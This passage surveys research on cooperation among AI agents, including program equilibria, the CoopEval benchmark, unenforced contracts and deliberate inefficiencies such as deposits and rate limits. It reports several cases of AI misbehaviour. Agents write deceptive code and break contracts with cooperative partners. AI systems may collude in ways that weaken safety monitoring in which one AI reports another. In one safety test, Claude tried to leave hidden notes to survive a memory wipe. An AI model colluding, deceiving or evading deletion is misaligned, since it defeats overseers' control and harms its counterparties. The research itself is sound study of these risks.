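Agents could also cooperate by reading each other's code, as in the earlier example of a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) illustrates this with two programmers deciding whether to let others use their disk space. He calls the pair of copies a program equilibrium because neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the self-copy program back to a 1984 paper.

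Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. With several players, each program checks all the others, and if one differs, the rest make the moves that hurt its owner most. This can support much the same wide range of outcomes as a repeated game between patient players. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could always cooperate while the other does so only half the time. The first would then earn 1 on average and the second 2.5. The programs can enforce an agreement, but the players still have to bargain over which one.

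The exact-copy rule is fragile, since even an extra space makes both programs defect. Two companies working separately would never write the same text, so they would have to agree on every character beforehand. If one company then fixed a bug without telling the other, cooperation would end. Agents built on language models would be especially hard to keep identical, because owners often change the agents' instructions and the notes the agents work from.

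Researchers have looked for programs that respond to another program's behavior rather than to how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proofs are sound, no opponent can exploit it.

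Two such programs will cooperate if they can search for long enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so what it proved would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies roughly that a system able to prove this much can also prove that both cooperate. Nobody knows how to write such a proof about a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

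Simulation requires less of the programs. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), one program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it runs the other program and cooperates only if that program does. When it meets a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 steps on average one cooperates outright, so all the others do too. A program that always defects earns 1.10 on average against this program, compared with 2 for one that always cooperates.

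Cooper and colleagues call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and consider simulation more robust because it treats programs that behave alike the same way. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can interpret. With three players, however, each simulation must run two opponents and starts 1.9 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

Language models can already read simple strategies fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time, even after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. It was still wrong about one program in six, which would be a serious problem if the stakes were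 high.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had another model, Kimi-K2, write programs for agents with different goals. When they told agents to deceive where it helped, some wrote code that seemed designed to mislead its reader. In simulated populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and stay in control. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that maximised only their own score displaced both. The experiment also assumed that agents ran the code they showed.

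Agents that understand each other well may cooperate against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues studied agents with partial knowledge of each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In their simulations, more knowledge led to more cooperation. This worries them because some safety methods rely on one AI system reporting another's misconduct. They suggest controlling how much agents can learn about each other.

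Ordinary commitments can harm outsiders too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Suppose two shops buy televisions for $400 each and sell them for $600. If one cuts its price to $550, the other automatically matches it. The first shop wins no customers and earns $150 per television instead of $200, so both shops keep charging customers $600.

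### Six models and four ways to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these arrangements in CoopEval. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had every combination of models play the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game.

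With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, and players saw their partner's recent record and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and they played under the winning one.

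The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
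| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because they worked so well in the public goods game, where each player faces two others at once. Repetition did slightly better in the trust game. Agents were also reasonably good at designing their own rules. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting, whatever the others did. Often only one agent had to propose a good contract, because the others voted for it.

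The last column shows the projected result if users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues calculated this from the payoffs they had measured, without running new games. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the models that cooperated badly lost users, and the remaining population achieved almost the whole gain. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 under mediation because it often failed to delegate, while Claude scored 0.86. Without a mechanism, the same process removed what little cooperation there was. Real users also care about price and convenience, so they might keep a cheap model that cooperates badly.

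The average score can be high even when the gains are split unequally. Payments let some models earn more than they would if everyone cooperated. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, while Claude scored 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous.

### Why fuller records did not help

In theory, the fuller records should have supported more cooperation. If an agent sees that its new partner defected in the last round, it needs the record of the partner's previous opponent to tell whether the partner cheated an honest player or punished a cheat. Without that record, agents that punish cheats get a bad reputation, so others have less reason to punish.

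The models did not use the records this way. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Fuller records include more players and more defections, so they may have given the models more reasons to defect. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good, and note that people also tend to judge reputations by simple rules.

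The gap between the two kinds of record is too small to be sure of. The error ranges overlap, and the fuller records did better in two of five versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence that reputation works less well than repetition is stronger, and that finding matters more for markets where agents mostly meet strangers.

Each combination of models and rules ran only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the results for particular models. For example, Claude's average payoff from contracts in the public goods game was 0.85, plus or minus 0.62. More importantly, the software made every payment the contracts required and the mediators always followed their published plans, so no agent had to prove a breach, collect a debt or guard against a bribed mediator.

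### Contracts that nobody enforces

The contract described at the start of this section makes cooperation the better choice only if defectors pay their victims the 1.5 in more than two-thirds of cases. AI agents may make thousands of deals worth a few dollars each, and no one will go to court over a deal that small.

Software can enforce some contracts without a court. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. Reaching the far corner was worth 20 points, and each leftover chip was worth 5. If one player uses a chip for the other's step now in return for help later, the other can break the promise and keep a chip worth 5 points.

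Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation in a chip-trading game beyond what ordinary trading achieved. In one version, the players' agreement became code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player who had promised a chip but couldn't supply it scored zero. In another, a language model read the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. But the software could track every chip, while in most real contracts somebody has to check whether the work was done well.

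Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, removed all enforcement. A customer's agent and a caterer's agent negotiated a supply contract and carried it out over several weeks, while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of runs, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to, or adding institutional incentives, cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents earned significantly less. An owner who cares only about profit would therefore leave the instruction out.

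The agents also negotiated poorly when a lot could go wrong. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Contracts may become more detailed in future as they become easier to draft, but unless prompted, these agents did not add clauses about what should happen if, say, a delivery was lost.

Enforceable terms can also fail if the parties can renegotiate them. Suppose a supplier spends $50,000 on a machine that is useful to only one buyer. The buyer can then demand a lower price, and a supplier who expects this won't buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested one proposed remedy, a renegotiable option contract, and found that it did not prevent hold-up between two language models. It also describes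 an earlier experiment in which models in the employer's role chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often relied on a bonus and trust. The models' choice seems sensible, given how often models break promises that nobody enforces.

A deposit avoids having to collect money afterwards. In a game from *M3-BENCH* (2026), partners who both keep an agreement earn 3 each. Without deposits, a player who breaks it alone earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If each side deposits 2 beforehand and a lone cheat's deposit goes to the victim, the cheat earns 3 and the victim 2. Cheating an honest partner then earns no more than keeping the agreement, and with a slightly larger deposit it would earn less. This works even between strangers who will never meet again, and a cheat can't escape by changing its name. But someone must hold the money and decide who broke the agreement.

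### Obstacles put back on purpose

Engineers sometimes make a system slower or more expensive than it needs to be. In 2018 the law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle called this "desirable inefficiency". The American stock exchange IEX, for example, sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update certain prices before a faster trader can take advantage of the old ones.

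Similar measures could restore some of what people lose when AI agents remove an old limit. Each has a drawback and can be bypassed.

| Measure | What it restores | Who pays | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposit** | A reason to keep a promise without guilt or fear of anger | Honest people with little spare cash | Falsely accuse the other side of a breach |
| **Fee** | A reason not to send requests that matter little | Everyone who applies, especially the poor | Use someone else's money or computers |
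| **Rate limit** | A bound on the work one sender can create | People with many good requests | Send under several names |
| **Delay** | Time to check facts or change one's mind | People in urgent need | Deal somewhere faster |
| **Proof that a person is present** | One voice per person | People without documents or free time | Pay people to lend their identities |
| **Required deletion** | A fresh start | Those the record would have helped | Keep a private copy |

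In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making computers solve a small puzzle for every email they sent, so that senders would spend computing time instead of money. If a puzzle took ten seconds, someone sending 20 emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would need about 116 days to send a million from one computer. However, a spammer who had hijacked 10,000 computers could send them in about 17 minutes.

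A rate limit doesn't favour the rich in the same way. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. It introduced the limit after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. A researcher with a seventh good idea has to wait or persuade a colleague to lead the application.

Limits of this kind need some way to tell people apart, since an agent can open a new account in seconds. An identity check shows that an account belongs to a person, but that person may never have read what the agent sent. Asking people to attend in person is stricter and restores some of the effort that once showed how much they cared. But it also keeps out people who are ill or can't leave work, as the queue for food parcels did.

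Delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. Shoppers in the European Union have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, which gives them time to reconsider a hasty decision. An agent that considers the same facts tomorrow may well reach the same conclusion, so making it wait achieves little by itself. Making an agent wait a day before signing a large contract is more useful if its owner receives a summary and can stop the deal.

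Deletion is hard to verify, and an agent may try to preserve the information. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude expected its developers to wipe its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later versions of itself. A deletion rule for agents would therefore have to cover their notes and messages as well as the main record.

### Obstacles that stop people but not agents

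Making a process laborious now mainly burdens people who do their own paperwork. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 claims, 60 of them written by agents, and brings back a long form to reduce the number. The form takes an agent two minutes and a person six hours. If half the people without agents give up, the office receives 80 claims, and the agents' share rises from 60% to 75%.

Charging fees has a similar problem. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking an employer to an employment tribunal, partly to discourage weak claims. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees had apparently deterred people with good cases as well as bad ones. The UK Supreme Court struck them down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice.

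The campaign group RadicalxChange therefore wants governments to get better at reading what people send. Its *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a dispute in Sydney over a car park that threatened a go-kart track. The track's supporters used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record was 800. The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. That looks exaggerated, since one person reading 200 words a minute would need about 29 hours, though responding to each submission would take much longer.

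RadicalxChange proposes software that groups submissions by viewpoint and looks for positions that people who usually disagree both support. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view. This removes the incentive to send copies, and people without agents don't have to do anything extra. But it also discards how many people hold each view, and a council may reasonably care whether 30 people or 3,000 want to keep a go-kart track. Someone could also invent many people who seem to have different views, so the software would still need identity checks. RadicalxChange itself promotes such tools, and it has proposed that the US Congress try them in five to ten members' offices.

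Charging or limiting the party that uses an agent is fairer than making the task harder for everyone. A court could let each person file one short claim for free and charge only for extra pages. Someone writing by hand would rarely reach that limit, but a law firm's agent would reach it at once. The firm could split a long claim into several short ones, so the court would have to treat related claims as one.

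### Why few will slow down alone

Two parties may adopt a contract or a mediator voluntarily because both expect to gain. People who profit from speed or full records have no such reason to give them up, and anyone who did so alone would lose out to competitors, as a lender would by ignoring old defaults. The stock exchange IEX offers its delay to anyone who wants it, but handles only a few percent of American share trading. Measures against speed or memory therefore usually have to bind all competitors.

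A large platform can sometimes impose such a rule without waiting for legislation. An online marketplace could require a deposit from every seller's agent, or limit how often each agent may change a price. This works as long as sellers depend on the marketplace more than it depends on them. If a competing site has no such rule, the sellers who gain most from speed will leave first.

People must also see the point of the rule. Trivedi and colleagues argue that coordination methods last only while the people involved accept them as legitimate, and that people otherwise resist or get around them. Applicants may tolerate a limit if it means that every application is read properly. If the office uses the limit to cut staff and still takes months to reply, they will have more reason to apply again under a relative's name.

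Some rules also stay effective longer than others. A company can change an agent within days, while a new law may take years. A puzzle or form designed to slow today's agents will barely slow agents two years from now, and making it harder would drive away more people. A limit of six applications per person will still work, as long as the office can tell who is applying.
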